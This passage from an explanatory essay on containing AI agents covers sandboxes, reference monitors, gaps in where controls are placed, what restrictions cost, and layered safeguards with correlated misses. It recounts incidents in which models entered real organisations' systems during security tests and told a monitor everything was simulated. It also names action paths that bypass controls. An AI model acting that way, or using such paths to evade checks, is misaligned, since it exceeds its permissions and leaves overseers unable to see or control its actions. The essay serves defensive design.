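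An agent can leak data over an approved connection. *AgentTrust* gives the example of an agent that sends out a customer database over a web connection it is allowed to use, without leaving its sandbox. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that failures along such connections led Anthropic to revise its designs.

*Sandlock* (2026), which presents a sandbox for agent code, extends the separation in Willison's two-model design to network access. One stage of a task reads untrusted content without network access, and another has network access but never receives that content. For the assistant, the first stage could read an invoice offline and pass only an amount and an account number to the stage that pays, though the account number could still be false, as in Willison's design.

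The last limit concerns the secret token that the bank requires with each payment. If the token is inside the sandbox, any code that runs there can copy it. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes a service that keeps credentials away from the code by running the harness separately from the sandbox. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes a related arrangement in which a firewall adds the credentials to requests as they leave the sandbox, so the agent can use an account without holding its credentials.

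### Anderson's reference monitor

Keeping the bank token where only the gate can use it has another benefit, because every payment then has to pass through the gate. The general requirement dates from 1972, when the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Some of these people might be malicious, and they could write and run their own programs. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that user may do. The mechanism that does this has to meet three requirements:

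1. Nobody can tamper with it.
2. It runs on every access.
3. It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Anderson showed that a computer of the time, the HIS 635, failed all three. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But to read or write a file, the program had to call the operating system, most of which ran with the confinement switched off, so the check did not run on every access. Even if the operating system itself counted as the checking mechanism, it was far too large to analyse completely, at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions with its supporting software, and test attackers had broken into it several times.

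Saltzer and Schroeder argue that protection software should be small because a mistake that allows unwanted access does not show up in normal use, since ordinary users never try that route. Finding it requires inspecting the code line by line, which is practical only if there is little code. They also recommend starting with no access and adding permissions, because an error in a list of permissions usually blocks something legitimate, so people notice it quickly. An error in a list of prohibitions lets something through and may go unnoticed.

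They also advise caution about reusing the result of an earlier check, since the user may have revoked access in the meantime.

To meet Anderson's first requirement, the assistant's gate has to keep its rules and running totals where the agent's scripts cannot write, or a script could raise the cap. To meet the second, it has to ensure that no other tool or script can reach the bank. This is easy to get wrong. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, an agent system called IronClaw sandboxes the tools the agent calls directly, but not those it reaches through a separate tool server. Another system, NemoClaw, puts the whole agent in a sandbox, which avoids most of this problem.

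The third requirement is hard to meet even for a simple check. The pseudocode for the daily cap takes less than a minute to read, but the cap works only if the harness and the operating system also work. A large language model used as a judge cannot meet the requirement at all, because nobody can completely analyse its billions of parameters.

Tether has a small, proved set of rules, but Sistla and colleagues say that its guarantees also rely on the operating system, the network proxy and the code that works out what a command did. To test that code, they had a model try to get past Tether on ten tasks. The attacks succeeded 40% of the time against an early version and never against the third, after the researchers had fixed gaps in how Tether traced commands. This is good progress, but Anderson warned against concluding too much about a system's security when test attackers fail, because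 they may have missed a flaw.

### Measuring what a control misses

In *guardscope* (November 2026), Toyoda and colleagues test Anderson's second requirement on agents. They compare a control's own records with activity in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which handles programs' requests to open files, start other programs and use the network.

They first identified 15 action paths, which are the different ways an agent's decision can turn into an effect. One path, for example, is a call to a tool on a remote server. They then considered eight placements for a control, including a baseline with no control, and worked out what would happen to an action on each path:

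- The action is checked if it passes through a point where the control applies its policy.
- It is bypassed if it takes effect without passing through such a point.
- It is prevented if something outside the policy, such as a firewall, blocks it.

Some results depend on how the operator has set up the system. Counting the results for each placement gives the following totals, which come from analysis and not from tests:

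| Where the control stands | Checked | Prevented | Bypassed | Depends on set-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 0 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| Gateway for remote tool calls | 1 | 0 | 11 | 3 |
| Same gateway, direct network access blocked | 1 | 1 | 9 | 4 |
| Gateway for all tool servers, direct network access blocked | 3 | 1 | 7 | 4 |
| Permission checks in the harness | 5 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| Permission checks in the harness, plus a gateway | 5 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
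| Policy engine inside the agent's process | 5 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| Kernel | 13 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Five paths bypass every control placed above the kernel. A kernel control could check four of them, and whether it could check the fifth depends on which events it monitors.

Kernel controls cover more activity than a gateway but provide less detail. A gateway receives the full content of a tool call, including the recipient and amount of a transfer, so it can enforce the assistant's daily cap on payments that pass through it. A kernel control could detect a connection to the bank by any program on the computer, but it could not read the amount or identify the user request that led to the connection. It would also record the activity of programs unrelated to the agent.

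Toyoda and colleagues classify AgentSpec, CaMeL and FORGE as policy engines inside the agent's process. The guarantees of such engines therefore cover only actions the agent takes through its harness, which is a serious limit for a coding agent that runs its own programs. A policy engine has far fewer paths to cover when an assistant has only two tools and can't run code, which is another reason not to give an agent abilities it doesn't need.

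The experiments used 15 actions, which covered only four of the 15 paths. Toyoda and colleagues ran the same scripted actions through a real harness each time, without a language model, while a separate sensor recorded kernel events. Before each run, they confirmed that the control refused a forbidden test action, because a control that has started may not yet be enforcing anything. A similar test of network limits might have exposed the misconfigured test environments that let models reach outside systems in 2026.

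On the paths tested, the controls above the kernel behaved as the analysis predicted. Permission checks in the harness and a gateway covered all seven tool calls, and the other eight actions took effect unchecked. The kernel control, ActPlane, did much worse than the 13 paths in the table might suggest. It checked seven actions, blocking one, and missed eight, including all seven tool calls. A kernel control covers only the events its developers have connected it to, and ActPlane's developers had not connected it to these.

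The first arrangement checked the seven tool calls, and ActPlane checked seven of the other eight actions. Running both should therefore cover 14 of the 15 actions, but Toyoda and colleagues did not test the combination. Using both may be inconvenient, since ActPlane loaded on only one of the three kernel versions they tried.

The finding about the five paths is plausible but largely untested, because the experiments included only one path. "Checked" means that the control applied its policy, so a badly written rule could still allow a harmful action on a path where every action is checked.

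### What tight containment costs

In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) measured how much security restrictions interfere with useful work. They ran 12 coding agents on 89 command-line tasks, three times each, at three levels of restriction. At the first level, the agent had administrator rights and unrestricted access to files and the internet. The second level removed the administrator rights. The third also made most of the file system read-only, limited network connections to 205 approved domains plus the agent vendor's own, and restricted privileges further.

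All 12 agents completed fewer tasks and cost more to run at the strictest level. Grok 4.5's success rate fell the least, by 7.1 percentage points, but its costs rose by 167%. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate fell by 18.3 points, while its costs rose by only 21%. An operator who chose between these agents using unrestricted tests could easily choose the wrong one.

Seven of the tasks were impossible at the strictest level because they required something the policy forbids. The results for the other 82 were:

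| Result of the run | No restrictions | No administrator rights | Strictest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 72.5% | 66.9% | 65.1% |
| Ran out of time | 12.0% | 14.5% | 16.4% |
| Wrong solution | 12.8% | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| Stopped early | 2.4% | 2.6% | 2.7% |

Removing administrator rights accounts for 5.6 of the 7.4 points lost. The network and file limits, which were added afterward, account for little of the loss, though they might have accounted for more if applied first. Network refusals were nevertheless the most common kind of block. Of the 2,051 runs at the strictest level with complete records, 500 had at least one network refusal, compared with 283 for privileges and 158 for files.

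The agents rarely gave up when something blocked them. Davidovich and colleagues studied two tasks more closely, with 100 restricted runs of each, and found that nearly all the extra cost came from building workarounds, such as compiling a tool from source code when the agent couldn't install it. The typical cost nearly tripled on one task, where the success rate stayed at 84%, and tripled on the other, where success fell from 90% to 29%. These workarounds stayed within the policy, but an agent this persistent is also more likely to find a gap in it.

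An operator can predict much of the drop in task success before any agent starts work by running known solutions under the planned policy and seeing which ones fail. Each task came with a reference solution, and for 50 tasks that solution still worked at the strictest level. Agents' success rate on those tasks barely changed, falling from 73.8% to 71.8%. On the 32 tasks that needed a different solution, it fell from 70.3% to 54.5%.

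The agents received no description of the restrictions and discovered them only through error messages. Telling them beforehand might reduce the wasted effort, but the researchers did not test this. They also measured only how much the restrictions hindered the agents, not how many attacks the restrictions would stop.

Harmless tasks can be blocked when two controls have different rules. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) evaluates a system with both a policy gate and a sandbox. The gate refused none of 54 harmless tasks, but the sandbox would have stopped six of them (11%) because the gate's rules allowed writing to a temporary folder that the sandbox did not. An operator could fix this by giving both controls the same list of writable folders.

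The same system let through 9 of 117 attempts to bypass its rules, while a baseline using Claude Opus 5 let through 53 of 59. The baseline stopped only 1 of 30 harmless cases. The comparison is rough because the sets of cases differed. Still, the extra security seems worth some lost work when an agent has powerful permissions.

Tight containment would probably hinder the payments assistant less than it hinders a coding agent, since the assistant does only a few kinds of work and needs few connections. But someone still has to maintain its list of permissions. If a supplier starts issuing invoices through a new website, the assistant cannot fetch them until someone approves the site. Sistla and colleagues point out that practical policies for SELinux, an access control system for Linux computers, took around five years to develop.

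## Combining safeguards in layers

The payments assistant's gate cannot detect a false message to the landlord, its monitor may react too late to stop a wrong payment, and its sandbox allows any payment within the limit. An operator can use all three so that one failure alone does not cause harm, an approach engineers call defence in depth.

The term "defence in depth" comes from military strategy, where an army prepares several lines of defence. Nuclear engineers use it for the barriers between a reactor's fuel and the outside world, such as the metal tubes around the fuel, the steel reactor vessel and the containment building. In computer security, Saltzer and Schroeder recommended a similar principle in 1975. A lock that needs two keys is safer than a lock that needs one, because different people can hold the keys and a single accident or deception is not enough to open it.

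*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) points out that combining safeguards adds no protection if they all have the same failure modes. Software engineers ran into this problem in the 1980s, when they hoped to make critical systems more reliable by having separate teams write the same program. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson found that independently written versions failed on the same inputs more often than chance would predict.

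### Three checks on one email

Suppose three checks examine every email the assistant proposes, and any one of them can block it. Each check misses 10% of violations and blocks 2% of acceptable emails.

A violation gets through only if all three checks miss it. If their errors are independent, this happens with probability 0.1³, or 0.1%. An acceptable email goes out only if all three checks allow it. Also assuming independence, this happens with probability 0.98³, or about 94.1%, so the checks block about 5.9% of acceptable emails. If the three checks always make the same errors, they miss 10% of violations and block 2% of acceptable emails, the same as a single check.

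For any number of checks m, with miss rates β₁ to βₘ and false-block rates α₁ to αₘ, the following limits hold however the errors are related:

- max(0, β₁ + … + βₘ − (m − 1)) ≤ share of violations that get through ≤ the smallest β
- the largest α ≤ share of acceptable actions blocked ≤ min(1, α₁ + … + αₘ)

Ray applies the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds to gates. Under these bounds, the stack's miss rate is at most that of its best check, and its false-block rate is at least that of its most restrictive check. For the three email checks, the miss rate is between 0% and 10%, and the false-block rate is between 2% and 6%.

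| How the errors are related | Violations let through | Acceptable emails blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No violation escapes all three; false blocks coincide | 0% | 2% |
| All errors are independent | 0.1% | 5.9% |
| Misses coincide; false blocks coincide | 10% | 2% |
| Misses coincide; false blocks never coincide | 10% | 6% |

The stack in the last row is worse than a single check, since it catches no more violations and blocks three times as many good emails. This can happen because misses and false blocks involve different emails. Three judges may all miss the same subtle leak while each blocks different harmless messages.

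The operator could also block an email only when at least two of the three checks flag it. If the checks' errors are independent, this rule would miss 2.8% of violations and block 0.12% of acceptable emails. Both rates are lower than for a single check, but this advantage also disappears if the errors coincide.

Real checks usually fall somewhere in between. For two checks with miss rates p₁ and p₂, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the share of violations that both miss as

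p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. If both miss 10%, this simplifies to 0.01 + 0.09ρ. They miss 1% together when ρ is 0, 4.9% when it is 0.43, and 10% when it is 1.

### Why checks make the same mistakes

Unrelated checks can fail together because some violations are harder to recognise than others. Suppose 90% of violations are easy, and each of three checks misses 2% of them. The other 10% are hard, and each check misses 82% of those. Each check then misses 10% of all violations. Even if the errors are independent within each group, all three checks miss 0.9 × 0.02³ + 0.1 × 0.82³ of the violations, or about 5.5%. That is 55 times the 0.1% predicted by multiplying the overall miss rates.

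Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests of seven jailbreak defences suggest that difficulty matters a great deal. It accounted for 71% of the association between the defences' failures, excluding pairs with the guard classifier. No pair of defences failed together clearly more often than two runs of the same attack succeeded together against an undefended model.

Using similar models is another cause. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes, where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation:

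k / (1 + (k − 1)r) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2.

As the number of judges k grows, the number of independent votes approaches 1/r, or about 2.6, so even a hundred judges of this kind would provide fewer than three. All nine models were wrong on 51 questions, while fewer than one such question would be expected if their errors were independent. These were language questions, not decisions about an agent's actions, but judges for agents use the same kinds of model.

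Checks also fail together when they rely on the same facts or settings. If the gate, the judge and the monitor all read the approved recipients from one file, a wrong address in that file causes the same error in all three. At Anthropic, one setting disabled both the biological-weapons classifiers and the record of what they would have flagged.

An operator may not know which model is acting as a judge. During one study, a provider used Claude Opus 4.8 to answer 50 of 112 batches of requests for Claude Opus 5. In 36 of those batches, the only sign of the substitution was a field recording which model had replied. An operator who paired the two models could therefore sometimes have had Claude Opus 4.8 checking twice.

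### What another layer has to add

A combination of checks is itself a single rule for turning information into a verdict, so the limit on trading misses against false blocks applies to it too. Ray's theorem on this limit therefore means that no combination can outperform the best possible use of the information its checks share.

More information cannot make the limit worse, because a rule can ignore it. It improves the limit only if it helps separate violations from acceptable actions at the miss rate the operator has chosen. For example, a reliable record of who requested a payment can help more than ten extra judges that read only the recipient and amount.

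A second judge can still be useful under the theorem, because real judges don't make the best possible use of what they read, and one may notice something another overlooks. The theorem also covers only decisions to allow or block. A low account balance helps in a different way, by limiting how much money can be lost if the judges allow a payment they should have blocked.

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026), the study in which the provider switched models, supports mixing different methods. Yang collected the verdicts of five safeguards on 560 agent actions that should be blocked. The safeguards were four language models acting as judges and the set of 174 text-matching rules in AgentTrust, which Yang also developed. All five examined the same actions, so the rules had little information that the judges lacked.

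Yang expresses the result as an equivalent number of independent layers, ln P / ln g, where P is the share of violations that every layer misses and g is the geometric mean of the layers' individual miss rates. Two layers that each miss 10% of violations count as two independent layers if both miss only 1% of violations, and as one if both miss the same 10%.

| Safeguards | Violations missed by all of them, out of 560 | Equivalent independent layers |
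|---|---|---|
| One layer alone | 55 to 107 | 1 |
| Two judges | 27 to 53 | 1.22 to 1.44 |
| Four judges | 19 | 1.65 |
| Rules and one judge | 7 to 14 | 1.86 to 2.09 |
| Rules and four judges | 2 | 2.77 |

Combining the rules with any one judge missed fewer violations than combining all four judges. Multiplying the five layers' miss rates predicts only 0.02 joint misses in 560, but two occurred, about 90 times as many. Choosing judges from different developers made little difference. In a separate test, each pairing of a DeepSeek judge with one of the other four judges was worth 1.26 to 1.34 layers.

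Yang also measured what a fourth layer adds to three judges. Across the four possible sets of three judges, the rules caught 86 violations that the judges had missed, and a fourth judge caught 22. Extra rules for cloud systems reduced the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but caught nothing that three judges had missed. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 86% of violations on its own, but caught nine that the judges had missed.

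These counts treat a violation referred to a human as missed. One judge referred 47 of the 560 violations, so its miss rate is 9.8% by this count but 1.4% if every referral counts as a catch. Which figure is more accurate depends on whether a person is available to decide the referred cases and decides them correctly.

The advantage of mixing rules and judges may be smaller elsewhere, because AgentTrust's developers had tuned or patched the rules using much of the test material. The rules missed 46 of 87 violations from a separate set, mostly involving cloud systems. On risky commands collected by another team, every layer missed most cases, and pairs of rules and a judge were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence. None of these tests included attacks adapted to the safeguards, and an attacker who knows the rules could write an action that matches none of them.

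### Anthropic's security tests in 2026

One mistaken belief can weaken several layers of safeguards, as the break-ins during Anthropic's security tests show. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes exercises in which a model had to find a hidden piece of information on another machine in a fictional network. Irregular, an outside company, provided the test environments. Anthropic told the models in the prompt that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the companies had left the connection open. While searching for the information, the models entered real organisations' systems.

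Anthropic had run the models without the classifiers that normally block hacking to measure the models' abilities. In August, it concluded that it had relied largely on one layer of safeguards, the configuration of the test environment.

The belief that the environment was sealed made the other safeguards seem unnecessary. The prompt also included this false claim, which Anthropic thinks may have led the models to question whether the systems they found were real. Mythos 5's statements that everything was simulated later misled the offline monitor as well. Trying to open an outside connection before each run would not have depended on this belief and would probably have exposed the mistake.

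Anthropic paused its outside security tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its internal ones. It also paused some riskier training environments for several weeks. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, the training pauses gave the company time to deploy real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes. Anthropic has since adopted the following practices for security tests, and has asked outside organisations that test unreleased models with reduced safeguards to do the same:

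| Layer | Practice | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Block internet access by default, and verify this before every test | An open connection that nobody has noticed |
| Sandbox | Have the model try to escape under supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox | A flaw in the isolation |
| Task | Confirm that the exercise has a solution | An agent looking outside the exercise because it cannot succeed within it |
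| Prompt | State the permitted targets, and write limits as instructions | A false claim about the environment |
| Live monitor | Give the monitor the permitted scope, and end the run if the model leaves it | A model that goes too far despite the other layers |

For its own tests, Anthropic built a classifier that looks for aggressive attempts to probe or escape the environment and for unexpected internet access. When the classifier flags an action, it blocks the tool call before execution, ends the task and alerts a human. Ending the task prevents the model from trying variations until one gets past the classifier.

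Anthropic then tested several safeguards separately on the three incidents it had studied most closely. The new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour. Claude Code's automatic mode and the offline monitor each failed on a different incident, so together they would have recognised all three. However, the offline monitor raises an alert only after the harm, so the two are not interchangeable.

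The live monitors' success is weaker evidence than it may seem, because Anthropic built them after learning about the incidents. Network isolation also cannot protect tests that deliberately give a model internet access. In a separate incident reported by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during such a test. Preventing such failures depends on clear limits, live monitoring and the model's own behaviour.

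### A layered design for the payments assistant

A good design for the assistant would combine layers that use different information or work by different means. One possible design has six:

| Layer | What it does |
|---|---|
| Containment | Keeps the assistant's money in a separate account with no overdraft. Scripts have no network access, and only the gate can use the bank token. |
| Data labels | Record whether each request, amount and account number came from the user or from an outside source. |
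| Rule gate | Enforces the daily caps and revocation, checks the approved list, and looks up an invoice again just before paying it. |
| Judge | Compares each outgoing email with the user's request and looks for personal data, without reading the assistant's reasoning. |
| User approval | Shows the user any new account number, and any message that would commit them to something they have not clearly requested. |
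| Monitor | Reads the whole run, compares it with the bank's records, and can withdraw the assistant's access to the token. |

Suppose the user asks the assistant to pay a plumber's invoice for 180 euros, which arrived by email. A model without access to tools extracts the account number, and the software labels it untrusted. The gate confirms that the user requested the payment, that the invoice is still unpaid and that the amount is within the caps. Because the account number came from an email, the gate shows it to the user beside the one used for the plumber's last invoice.

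If an attacker has changed the account number, the user may notice the difference. If the user approves the payment anyway, the assistant loses 180 euros. The gate counts payments by account number, so the assistant can't lose more than the daily cap to that account. If the gate's counter also fails, the balance of the separate account still limits the loss. The monitor can then alert the user that the plumber's usual account received nothing.

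The same layers address the five ways in which a permitted action can go wrong, but each case leaves a gap:

| What goes wrong | Main layer | Another layer that may help | What remains uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| A message has the wrong meaning | Judge | User approval | A false statement that fits everything the judge and user know |
| Harmless steps add up to harm | Rule gate, with a cap on total spending | Containment and the monitor | A harmful combination of facts that no rule describes, such as the nuts in Mia's hamper |
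| A fact changes | Rule gate, with a fresh lookup | User approval for addresses not used recently | A change that appears in no record, such as a new owner of an old email address |
| The request comes from someone without authority | Data labels | User approval | A source the user told the assistant to trust, but an attacker has altered |
| The user has an unstated aim | User approval | Judge | A wish the user never expressed and does not think of when approving |

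The first and last rows have the weakest protection because their main layers depend on the judgement of a model or a person. Saving emails as drafts by default would help with the last row but make the assistant less useful.

A system can easily have several layers against one threat and none against another. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) sorts threats into 28 groups by timing and by the part of the agent system involved. Seven of these groups fall outside the claimed coverage of every defence it reviews.

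### What the layers cost

If the assistant proposes 40 emails and transfers a week and a judge takes 2 seconds to check each, the judge adds only 80 seconds of delay a week, though user approval can take much longer. Several checks can run at the same time so the assistant waits only for the slowest one, but this uses more computing power than running them in order and stopping at the first block.

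OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models, although this varies substantially. The estimate covers OpenAI's own training and evaluation work, so monitoring an assistant with a few simple tools could take much less computing power.

OpenAI's system is layered. Detectors read the model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to more thorough automated investigators, which examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the whole run. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. That may be fast enough for some long training runs, but a payments assistant could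 empty its account well within half an hour if nothing else limited it.

False blocks also accumulate. Suppose the rule gate wrongly stops 1% of acceptable emails and transfers, the data labels 5% and the judge 2%. Together they wrongly stop between 5% and 8%, or about 7.8% if their errors are independent. With 40 acceptable emails and transfers a week, the user would have to deal with about three false blocks. The operator could reduce this by sending only some actions to the judge, but the judge would then miss violations in the rest.

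Building the layers also takes time. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its research environments and extended its monitoring. In spring 2026, before its incidents came to light, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work.

### Testing layers alone and together

One objection to defence in depth is that it encourages false confidence. An operator who multiplies three 10% miss rates may believe that only one violation in a thousand gets through, and so may give the agent too much freedom. Agreement between checks can also mislead. When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time.

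One advantage of layering is that developers can test each safeguard alone. When the layers run together, a broken one may go unnoticed if the others catch the violations it should have stopped. Anthropic's separate tests showed which safeguards would have failed on each incident.

Testing defences separately does not show how they behave together. Alotaibi and Ahmed combined separate measurements of their seven defences to estimate that the full stack would refuse 60% of harmless test prompts, but it refused 83%. The estimate for successful attacks was also too low in every comparison precise enough to judge. One possible reason is that some defences alter the prompt, so the next defence receives different input from when it was tested alone.

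Results can also depend on the attack. In the same study, a guard classifier reduced the success rate of one attack from 74% to 3%, while five of the other six defences made no clear difference. A second kind of attack succeeded against the classifier 19% of the time. An operator who tested only the first attack would have overestimated how well the classifier, the strongest layer, worked.

The operator therefore also needs to test the complete stack, then repeat the test with one layer switched off at a time. Garby and colleagues did this with CaMeL's label policies and found that the fixed plan had already stopped nearly all the attacks. A layer that adds little in this test may still be worth keeping if it protects against a different threat, but the operator should not count it as extra protection against the threat tested.

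Very low miss rates are hard to confirm by testing. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.1% of violations get through, an operator needs to run about 3,000 test violations without a miss. In Yang's study, two of 560 violations got past all five layers, which is consistent with a true miss rate of about 0.04% to 1.3%. Claims that a stack misses only one violation in a thousand will therefore often rest on multiplying the layers' individual miss rates, and measurements of judges give good reason to doubt the result.

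The objection applies less to containment, because a limit that the bank enforces does not depend on how often the judges are wrong together.
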